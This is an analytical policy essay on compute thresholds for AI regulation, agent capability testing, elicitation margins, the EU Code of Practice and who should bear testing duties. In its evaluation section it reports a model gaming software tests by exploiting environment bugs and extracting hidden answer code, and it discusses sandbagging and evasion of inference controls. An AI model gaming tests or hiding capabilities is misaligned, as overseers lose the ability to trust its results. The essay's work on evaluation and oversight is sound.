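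This calculation assumes training can remove all of the loss, but DeepMind's law includes a constant that no amount of training removes. If that constant made up four-fifths of the loss, cutting the total by 2 per cent would mean cutting the rest by 10 per cent, which would take about twice as much compute.

General loss is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning improves an agent. This rule would count none of the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method called UL2R that greatly improved a model with only 0.1 to 1 per cent more compute. They wanted to spare regulators tracking small changes, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. For a developer's own fine-tuning, however, their rule is weaker than today's laws, which have no such minimum.

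The second adjustment covers reused models, which include distilled models and two kinds from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one faster. The law could cover every model taught by one above the threshold, however small the new model is. Alternatively, it could divide the threshold for reused models by the factor by which reuse cuts their training compute, up to a maximum of ten. At that maximum, the thresholds would be 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States.

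The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. Among language models, Orca used about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its two teachers, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's. But a student that uses a tenth of the compute isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. In a comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5.

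Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. They suggest thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 for a more cautious regulator. The experiments used small models, and the 76 per cent saving came from an image-recognition model. The same method saved 59.9 per cent on a small GPT model and 39.2 per cent on BERT, an early language model.

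The last adjustment is for inference. Adding run-time operations directly to the training total would change almost nothing, since even a long agent task takes less than a millionth of the compute used to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Pistillo and Villalobos instead start from a baseline, the inference compute that goes with a given amount of training when the developer balances model size and data. They convert anything above it into training compute at these rates:

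| Kind of task | Inference compute, relative to the baseline | Counts as this much more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and programming | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The rates come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected a saving of only about tenfold on most language tasks. The rate for most tasks is therefore generous.

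In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of 10^11 FLOP. If it uses 10^15 instead, it counts as a 10^26 model. They call this an excess of three orders of magnitude, but 10^15 is four orders of magnitude above 10^11.

A bigger problem is that the baseline of 10^11 FLOP is too low. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used per request, but a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^11 FLOP to write a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, a thousand times the baseline. Read literally, the rule would multiply the training compute of almost every chatbot by 100. A workable version would need a baseline for whole answers, and someone would have to decide how long a normal answer is.

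### Separate limits and lower thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoids these conversions by giving post-training its own limit. The treaty, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

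The post-training limit is mainly for models that exist before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and many had open weights. Nobody could recall those weights, but a limit could stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

Inspectors would find a fixed limit easier to apply than a percentage, because they would need to know only the size of the new run. But a limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow large improvements. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty would allow it if the inspectors approved. The treaty would forbid post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2's, which took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

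The draft also lets people keep, outside monitored sites, up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, 16 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks.

Few other proposals set a numerical limit on post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and its table of thresholds gives such a limit only for MIRI's. Four of the eight would ban training above a set amount of total training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

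The simplest way to allow for additions is to lower the existing threshold, which requires no new measurements. Moving the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP has the same effect as assuming every model will gain the equivalent of ten times its training compute. Heim and Koessler suggested a safety buffer of about this size. The lower threshold would cover all the DeepSeek models discussed so far and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

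Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that by the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 might therefore have roughly doubled the number of developers under scrutiny, which a regulator could probably manage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws set.

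Heim and Koessler called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP "a very cautious approach" in 2024, because it would burden many developers whose models later proved harmless. They thought it might become justified if society failed to adapt to more capable models. But cheaper computing is a reason to raise thresholds, since it lets more small developers reach any fixed threshold.

The right threshold also depends on what the screen is for. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025, a series prepared for the European Commission's research centre). That aim calls for a threshold higher than 10^25 FLOP, because about 20 models were already above that level at the end of 2024. The threshold would need to be lower to catch capable agents built on smaller models.

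### Giving some operations more weight

Epoch AI, in its article with Google DeepMind's policy writers, points out that an operation used for reasoning training usually adds more ability than one used for pre-training. A plain sum therefore underestimates reasoning models. A regulator could correct for this with a weight, w:

weighted compute = pre-training + w × reasoning training

However, no single value of w seems to work. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models perform like ordinary models with ten times the training compute. If the reasoning training took 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, w would have to be 90 to match that estimate. If it took 2.4 per cent, the estimate for R1-Zero, w would have to be 375. But some developers now use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as xAI reportedly did for Grok 4. A weight of 90 would then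 make the model's weighted total about 45 times the compute actually used.

A rule that both weighted reinforcement learning and made an allowance for inference would almost certainly count too much. *How Well Does RL Scale* argues that reinforcement learning gives surprisingly small returns as developers scale it up, and that most of its benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. If so, the rule would count much of the same gain twice.

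Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a measure that includes inference directly, as a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Ord's rule of thumb has this form, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 0.7. The score is easy to calculate once somebody has chosen the weights. But no single value of b suits a general-purpose model, because b should be high for competition mathematics, where longer reasoning helps a great deal, and close to zero for recalling obscure facts, where it hardly helps.

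### A small model that reaches 10^26 on paper

Suppose a company trains a small model with 10^23 FLOP, using the outputs of a stronger teacher, and users then run it with very long reasoning. A regulator who applied the full allowances would multiply by 10 for the teacher and by 100 for the inference:

10^23 × 10 × 100 = 10^26 FLOP

At the 2024 rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, training this model would cost about $70,000. On paper, its compute would reach the American threshold and be ten times the European one.

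Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024. Many models are trained partly on the outputs of stronger ones, and anyone can run an open-weight model for longer, so the full allowances could apply to a large share of these models.

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so with these allowances a model would need only 10^22 FLOP of training to reach it. Scher and colleagues, who want to ban frontier training, describe models of that size as innocuous so far. 10^22 FLOP is also a tenth of the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP. The heaviest duties are meant for a small group of general-purpose models, but these allowances would extend them to models too small to count as general-purpose.

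The result also depends on which estimates the regulator chooses. Published estimates of the savings from distillation range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, and heavy inference might be worth 10 to 100 times the training compute. The model's adjusted total could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Multiplying the allowances also assumes that the gains are independent, which nobody has established. Suppose the small model fails 40 of 100 tasks, and distillation and longer reasoning would each fix 20 of those on their own. Together they would fix all 40 only if they fix different tasks. If they fix the same 20, using both is no better than using one, and a multiplier of 1,000 would be far too high.

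The gains from distillation and extra inference compute probably overlap considerably, because much of what a student model learns from a reasoning model is how to reason at length. The two could also reinforce each other, since a model that has never learned to check its work gains little from extra time. To find out, researchers would have to test a model with neither addition, with each alone and with both, then repeat the tests for different tasks and model sizes. Epoch AI says such interactions are still poorly understood.

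### Amounts that developers cannot report

A developer can report how much compute it used for training, but users decide how much inference compute to use after release. With an open-weight model, the developer may never find out how much they used.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes three reforms that would make this computation more visible without converting it into training FLOP:

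- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can choose for a single call to the model, and support the declaration with signed technical specifications and logs.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget, as well as at ordinary settings.
- Providers would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

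The European code of practice for general-purpose models could include all three as technical annexes. The main weakness of the declaration is that it covers only one call. An agent may make hundreds, so a scaffold can divide a long job among them and stay within the declared limit on each. Caparelli Piochi also acknowledges that the declaration works only where the provider controls the servers, that the reforms leave out distillation, and that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

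Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, assuming a cooperative provider and users with limited skills and resources. He judges none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a training run does.

A teacher's compute can be just as hard to establish. The student's developer may only have bought access to a closed model whose owner doesn't disclose its training compute, and a developer that copied the outputs without permission has a reason to deny using a teacher. A company could also train a large model, never release it and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher an "incognito" model and say that catching it depends on whether regulators check models that stay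 inside the company.

It isn't clear when a model counts as having a teacher. If DeepSeek-V3 is a reused model because its training data included answers from OpenAI's models found on the internet, the tenfold allowance would apply to almost any developer that trains on recent online text.

Scaffolds have no natural FLOP value. A few lines of code that preserve a model's earlier reasoning take almost no computation, yet they can greatly improve its performance on one task without helping on another. A regulator could estimate a scaffold's compute-equivalent gain, but only by testing the model with and without it. The regulator would then already know what the agent can do and would have little reason to convert the result into FLOP.

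### Should the count stop at pre-training?

Heim and Koessler would leave all these additions out of the count. They argue that scaling laws describe how performance rises with pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold that adds fine-tuning to the total. They also considered adding it unnecessary because fine-tuning usually took so little compute. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it took about 14 per cent as much as pre-training. They add that many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that measuring and reporting each version would be a heavy burden.

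They still wanted regulators to account for the additions. Their scheme builds a safety buffer into the threshold and has evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements when they test a model that has crossed the threshold. The developer would repeat those tests periodically, and whenever its changes amounted to a new model family.

Epoch AI replies that pre-training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Since then, the compute used for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Developers also use models to filter data, score answers and build practice environments, and the usual count leaves out much of that compute. Epoch AI doubts that updating the threshold would be enough, because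 the methods keep changing. But it expects the most advanced abilities to appear first in the models with the most compute, so it would keep the compute measure and combine it with evaluations.

On this point the evidence since 2024 favours Epoch AI. DeepSeek used more than 10 per cent as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training, so the claim that counting post-training makes little difference no longer holds. It matters for a model like V4-Pro, because post-training may well have pushed it past the European threshold. Counting only pre-training would also give developers a reason to label more of their work post-training, although V3.2's extra training on 944 billion tokens could fit either label.

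Heim also co-wrote a report with Erben and others that recommends a broader count. They would include by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They note that not every author agrees with every claim.

The objection about burden is still strong for firms that fine-tune someone else's model, but much weaker for the original developer, which plans and pays for all its own training and can keep a running total.

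### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules by the models they would miss, the harmless models they would catch and how easily an outsider could check the figures.

| Rule | Likely misses | Likely false alarms | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count pre-training only | Models improved by reasoning training, distillation, inference or scaffolds | Large but harmless models | Yes, mostly from computing records |
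| Count all of the developer's own training | Models improved by a teacher, inference or scaffolds | Slightly more than with pre-training only | Yes, with records of each stage |
| Count fine-tuning only above 15% | Models improved by efficient fine-tuning, such as R1-Zero | Few extra | Only if the original total is known |
| Tenfold allowance for reused models | Students whose developers hide the teacher | Weak students of strong teachers | Rarely |
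| Allowance for model expansion | Models improved in other ways | Models that saved less than the rule assumes | Yes, if the developer documents the expansion |
| Allowance for inference | Agents that depend on scaffolds | Almost any model that users can run for longer | Only on a cooperative provider's servers |
| Extra weight for reasoning training | Models improved by a teacher or scaffolds | Models whose long reinforcement learning added little | Yes, if records separate the stages |
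| Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Capable agents below 10^24 | Many ordinary mid-sized models | As easily as today |
| Separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training | Models improved by efficient post-training, inference or scaffolds | Large but harmless modifications | Yes, if inspectors can monitor the chips |

Counting all of a developer's own training is the easiest improvement on counting pre-training alone, because it covers models like V4-Pro with little extra effort. It doesn't address small students distilled from strong teachers. For those, a rule based on the teacher makes more sense than a fixed multiplier, provided it exempts very small students and applies only where the developer knows or controls the teacher. New York's repealed clause worked roughly this way and set a minimum cost for the student.

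A regulator who wants to catch more sub-threshold models would do better to lower the threshold than to multiply each model's compute by uncertain allowances for these additions. Developers could still tell before training whether the rule applied to them, and the regulator could estimate how many models it would have to examine. But each further cut would bring in more ordinary models, and a threshold low enough to catch every small model that might become a capable agent would no longer narrow down which models need testing.

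## Could regulators test the finished agent, and who would have to do it?

Regulators could test finished agents, and government institutes in Britain and the United States already do. A useful test measures what a particular kind of attacker could achieve with a model, given good tools and a realistic budget, and leaves a margin for later improvements. The European Union's Code of Practice describes most of this test, but only for models in the systemic-risk class. For smaller models, somebody would first have to decide which ones to test, and no company in the chain from developer to user can test every agent.

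### Designing the test

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators who leave out additions such as tools and careful prompts may underestimate the risk, as AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains. A test that allows for such additions could have five steps:

1. Choose a threat, and an attacker with a stated level of skill, money and time.
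2. Give the model the tools, scaffold and fine-tuning that this attacker could obtain.
3. Run the agent with several inference budgets.
4. Plot its success against spending, and compare the curve with a limit chosen in advance.
5. Add a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a company has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, and plans to publish the weights. Evaluators are worried about a criminal with ordinary computer skills who wants to break into a particular small company and can spend $100 on running the model. They build 40 simulated company networks and decide that the model fails the safety test if its agent breaks into at least 20 per cent of them. The table gives invented results.

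| Spending per network | Simple loop | Better scaffold and fine-tuning | Safety test for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 (5%) | Pass |
| $10 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | Pass |
| $100 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | Fail |
| $1,000 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | Fail |

Evaluators would clear the model if they stopped at $10, or if they used only the simple loop, whatever they spent. They would find the problem only by combining the better scaffold with a $100 budget.

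The choice of threat matters as much as the budget. A criminal who would accept any victim could spend the same $100 on 100 companies, at $1 each, and expect to break into about five. A 5 per cent success rate may be tolerable when the attacker wants one particular victim but alarming when any victim will do, so each threat needs its own limit.

Forty networks are also too few for a firm result. Five successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate from roughly 5 to 26 per cent, so even the pass at $10 is doubtful. Testing more networks would narrow that range but cost more, mostly because of the largest budget. Running the better agent at all four levels costs $44,440, including $40,000 for the $1,000 runs. Evaluators who stop as soon as the model fails would skip those runs and spend $4,440.

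### How large should the margin be?

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on its abilities, because someone may find better enhancements later. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a level of ability below the dangerous one. An evaluator can create this buffer by lowering the success rate required to count a model as able to do a task, or the number of such tasks that triggers the measures.

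Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic counted a dangerous task as done if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and considered the model to have reached a danger threshold if it could do at least half the tasks. In the invented test, lowering the limit from 20 to 10 per cent would make the model fail at $10 as well.

Part of such a buffer covers only what attackers can already do by trying repeatedly. The rest has to cover new methods and cheaper computing. If inference prices keep falling at the rate Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, a criminal with $10 will be able to buy a run in a year and a half that now costs $100. Evaluators could allow for this by reading the curve at ten times the attacker's present budget.

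New methods are harder to allow for. Davidson and colleagues say regulators could set better buffers if researchers measured how quickly enhancements improve and whether their combined effect has a limit.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers may need a smaller buffer, because it can watch how customers use the model and restrict features or the number of requests when a dangerous enhancement appears. A developer that publishes the weights can't do either, so its buffer would have to cover every enhancement people might invent while the model is in use. With a buffer that large, many harmless models would also fail.

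### From the model's ceiling to the attacker's means

The test above measures what one kind of attacker could do, not the most the model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving in the same direction, increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. They argue that a model's absolute ceiling is becoming too hard to find, because evaluators would have to keep raising their budgets and trying more scaffolds.

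This makes the test finite, but it relies on a good guess about the attacker. A state may have so much money and expertise that evaluators would again have to search for the limit of what the model can do. Evaluators can also miss a simple change, as they could have missed the two settings that tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not foresee everything others do with a model.

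They call any improvement that doesn't come from pre-training or standard post-training a non-model gain, and the type of gain affects how well a test can allow for it:

- Inference gain comes from more computation at run time. Evaluators can measure it by raising the budget, and Goemans and colleagues consider it the easiest to forecast.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Evaluators can copy these if they know about them, but it is hard to predict the next one.
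- Asset gain comes from things that few people have, such as classified data, secret software flaws or special laboratory equipment. Most evaluators have no access to these, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities.

Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, to show how large the gains from restricted assets might be. The closest match in Davidson and colleagues' survey is a gain on a mathematics benchmark equivalent to 1,700 times the training compute, from fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues treat that group of estimates with caution, and the data was not a restricted asset in Goemans and colleagues' sense. The size of gains from secret data is therefore still unknown.

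Goemans and colleagues also expect three gains to matter more in future: models controlling robots, models learning after release, and large numbers of agents interacting in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. Learning after release would especially complicate testing, because the version in use would no longer be the one evaluators had examined.

### What the European code requires

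The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models, and covers models rather than the systems built from them. But it requires signatories to consider the software around the model and the computation available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

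The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the Code's elicitation requirements (Appendix 3.2) in its comparison *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must match what likely misusers could manage and how the provider expects people to use the model. Possible measures include changing the run-time computation, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. This is close to the standard that Goemans and colleagues describe.

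Signatories must also define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large this margin must be.

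The Code has two kinds of trigger for testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose themselves, which they can define by time, training compute, inference compute or the tools the model can use. They carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and another whenever they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include:

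- further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

If the provider makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In the report, the provider has to explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

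Companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set thresholds by capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Code's requirements. The practices reported for 2025 included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and results for some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests that counted a success in any of five attempts. Because a company writes its own framework, it also decides, within the limits of the law, how much effort to put into drawing out its model's capabilities in tests.

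### One model with three time horizons

Even a well-equipped test can produce very different results depending on how evaluators score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

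METR calculated the time horizon at 50 per cent success in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a law required extra safeguards for any agent with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but covered under either alternative. The model and its recorded attempts would be the same in all three cases.

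How a test should score cheating depends on the threat. Counting cheats as failures makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but less so when evaluators are worried about hacking, because finding a flaw in the test environment takes some of the same skills. Counting every cheat as a success can be just as misleading, since an agent that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work. A regulator would need to choose the scoring method before the test and ask for a separate report of any cheating attempts.

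METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The suite also has few long tasks; only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

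The cheating rate can also depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks, so two honest evaluators could get different rates from the same model.

A model may also underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026) warns that recent frontier models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, which could make safety results unreliable. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If METR sees much less misbehaviour in later models, it might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out.

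Access is already a problem for outside testers. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

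The Code gives outside evaluators a stronger position once a model is on the market. Signatories must normally give some of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Models that nobody has to test

The Code's testing requirements apply only once a model enters the systemic-risk class. So the company in the invented example could publish its model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, without anyone having to run the test that the model would fail.

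Government testers may overlook such models too. AISI says that in its first year it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, and that training compute was one way to identify them. It acknowledged that this approach could miss others. It has since tested open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which testers can download and examine without the developer's cooperation. The gap is widest for small closed models, because outsiders may not know how much compute went into them or what they can do without safeguards.

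A cheap preliminary test could narrow the gap. In the invented example, running the better agent at only $1 and $10 per network costs $440. Its success rate rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, and if it gains the same amount from the next tenfold increase, it will reach the 20 per cent limit at $100, which would be enough to trigger the full test. With the simple loop, the projected rate at $100 would be only 5 per cent, and the model would skip the full test. Preliminary tests therefore need a good scaffold, which a public institute could maintain and share with small developers.

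The computation for testing 300 models this way would be affordable, at about $132,000 for each threat, although staff would probably cost more. The results would be noisy. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen, so the institute would have to keep the tasks private and replace them from time to time.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a similar American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required registration and benchmark results for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more. Executive Order 14110 instead set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations rather than 10^26.

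A lower threshold for models trained on one subject makes sense because they can be dangerous at a much smaller size. When researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, it generated tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. A regulator could set a similar threshold for models trained to find software flaws. General-purpose agents would be harder to single out, since most developers now train their models to use tools.

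The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if someone brings it evidence. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office could find this evidence itself. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and for the safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

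They also asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on capabilities, but their main worry was that the compute threshold would soon cover too many models. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Its full duties would be a heavy burden for hundreds of small developers, so a regulator covering small models would probably need lighter duties for any that fail a preliminary test.

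One test at release isn't enough either. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep reassessing released models as new techniques appear, and watch for them on agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media. A new scaffold might work with hundreds of models, so retesting all of them each time would be impractical. Evaluators could try it on a few of the strongest models in each price range and test more widely only if the results improve sharply. With an open-weight model, a bad result would come too late to withdraw the weights, but evaluators could still warn the people who have to defend against the agent.

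### Who should run the tests?

Suppose the company in the example publishes its model's weights, and a security firm fine-tunes them on records of successful break-ins. A start-up then puts the modified model into a scaffold and sells it as a tool for finding weaknesses in company networks. One customer runs the tool on rented chips to attack a competitor. Any of these companies might have prevented the attack, but each knew only part of what was happening.

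The developer is usually chosen to do the testing. It knows the model best, normally has the most money and can test before anyone else has the weights. But it can't foresee the security firm's data or the start-up's scaffold. Making it responsible for everything others add would discourage it from publishing weights, even for harmless uses. A narrower duty would be to test with standard scaffolds and realistic budgets, then tell those who build on the model what the tests covered, as Goemans and colleagues recommend.

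Only the security firm, as the modifier, knows what it changed. Fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill or remove the developer's safeguards, so a test of the original weights may no longer apply. But Europe's one-third rule would exempt the firm because its training used little compute. A rule that covered every modifier would reach tens of thousands of people, many of them hobbyists who couldn't run a serious test. Ansari cites a proposal by Williams and colleagues to start with voluntary guidance for downstream developers and duties for the original developers, and to regulate downstream developers directly only later. Regulators could also limit the testing duty to modifiers who train on risky subjects such as hacking.

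The start-up that builds the agent is the strongest candidate to test it, because it is the first to have the finished product. Goemans and colleagues think the builder should take at least some responsibility when its system is much more capable than the underlying model. They note that laws on product liability, data protection and consumer protection often require this already. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, a developer that would benefit if others shared the responsibility, but the argument is sound for a product like this one.

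Most builders add little, though, and Goemans and colleagues admit that the few who matter are hard to find. A regulator could compare each agent with the same model in a standard scaffold and place duties only on builders whose agents do much better. That group might be small for software tasks, since METR found no clear advantage for elaborate commercial scaffolds over simpler ones. The rule would still miss scaffolds published as free code and any that criminals write for themselves.

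A regulator could instead supervise the whole company, an approach Goemans and colleagues call entity governance. The regulator would examine how the company makes decisions, who is responsible for risk, and whether staff review a new scaffold or a larger inference budget before release. Stricter versions would require the company to register or obtain a licence. Entity governance avoids arguments about whether each addition creates a new model, and would cover large companies' small models, which a compute threshold misses.

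But small companies with capable models might again escape regulation, because such rules usually apply only to companies above a certain size. California already combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing can protect established companies from competition and that internal reviews can become mere paperwork. Supervising companies also does little about open-weight models or projects that no single organisation runs.

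### What cloud providers could see

The cloud provider in the example never chose the model or the target, but it can see the customer and the computation. Supporters of a role for cloud companies point out that they already keep records and can cut customers off. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to use this position:

- Providers could verify who their customers are, as banks do.
- Software could scan a selected part of customers' activity for signs of particular misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens.
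- Providers could look for unusual patterns of computation without reading the content.

Each of these measures has a serious weakness. Identity checks may conflict with privacy law. Scanning content is harder when a customer rents hardware and runs its own model, and it may be neither legal nor affordable on a large scale. An attack may also use too little computation to stand out, since a long run with a cheap model can cost about a dollar.

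Goemans and colleagues therefore think the signals would work best together. A provider might inspect selected records only if automatic scanning found suspicious content, computation rose sharply, and the customer had no known legitimate reason for the work. Identity checks on people who run models would go further than the US rules proposed in 2024, which focused on foreign customers who train large models.

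Ansari surveyed 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or control inference, using documents from four vendors. He gave his top rating to the 15 with a commercial basis, but this doesn't mean that the technology is good enough for a regulator. Those in his next category need about two to three years of further work, and those that depend on unfinished research need five to ten.

The ratings rest mainly on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

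Ansari then asked who might try to defeat the mechanisms. A user can spread a forbidden job across many accounts, and a company can lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the safeguards in its weights, although controls that a platform applies from outside the model may survive. He therefore expects the mechanisms to work only when the provider cooperates and users have limited skill, and not against a state.

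His ratings also apply only to models on commercial services. If the customer in the example downloaded the fine-tuned weights and ran them on a private computer, no cloud provider would see anything, and nobody could stop the agent or add a control from outside.

Goemans and colleagues discuss two further kinds of protection. Agent governance would give agents unique identifiers, limit what they can access and set rules for how they communicate with each other. The identifiers would help websites and companies recognise agents that follow the rules, but a criminal could leave them out. Societal resilience means making potential targets harder to harm. For example, the US AI Action Plan requires researchers with federal funding to order genetic material from suppliers with robust screening. Wider screening could hinder someone planning a biological attack, whichever model they used and wherever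 they ran it.
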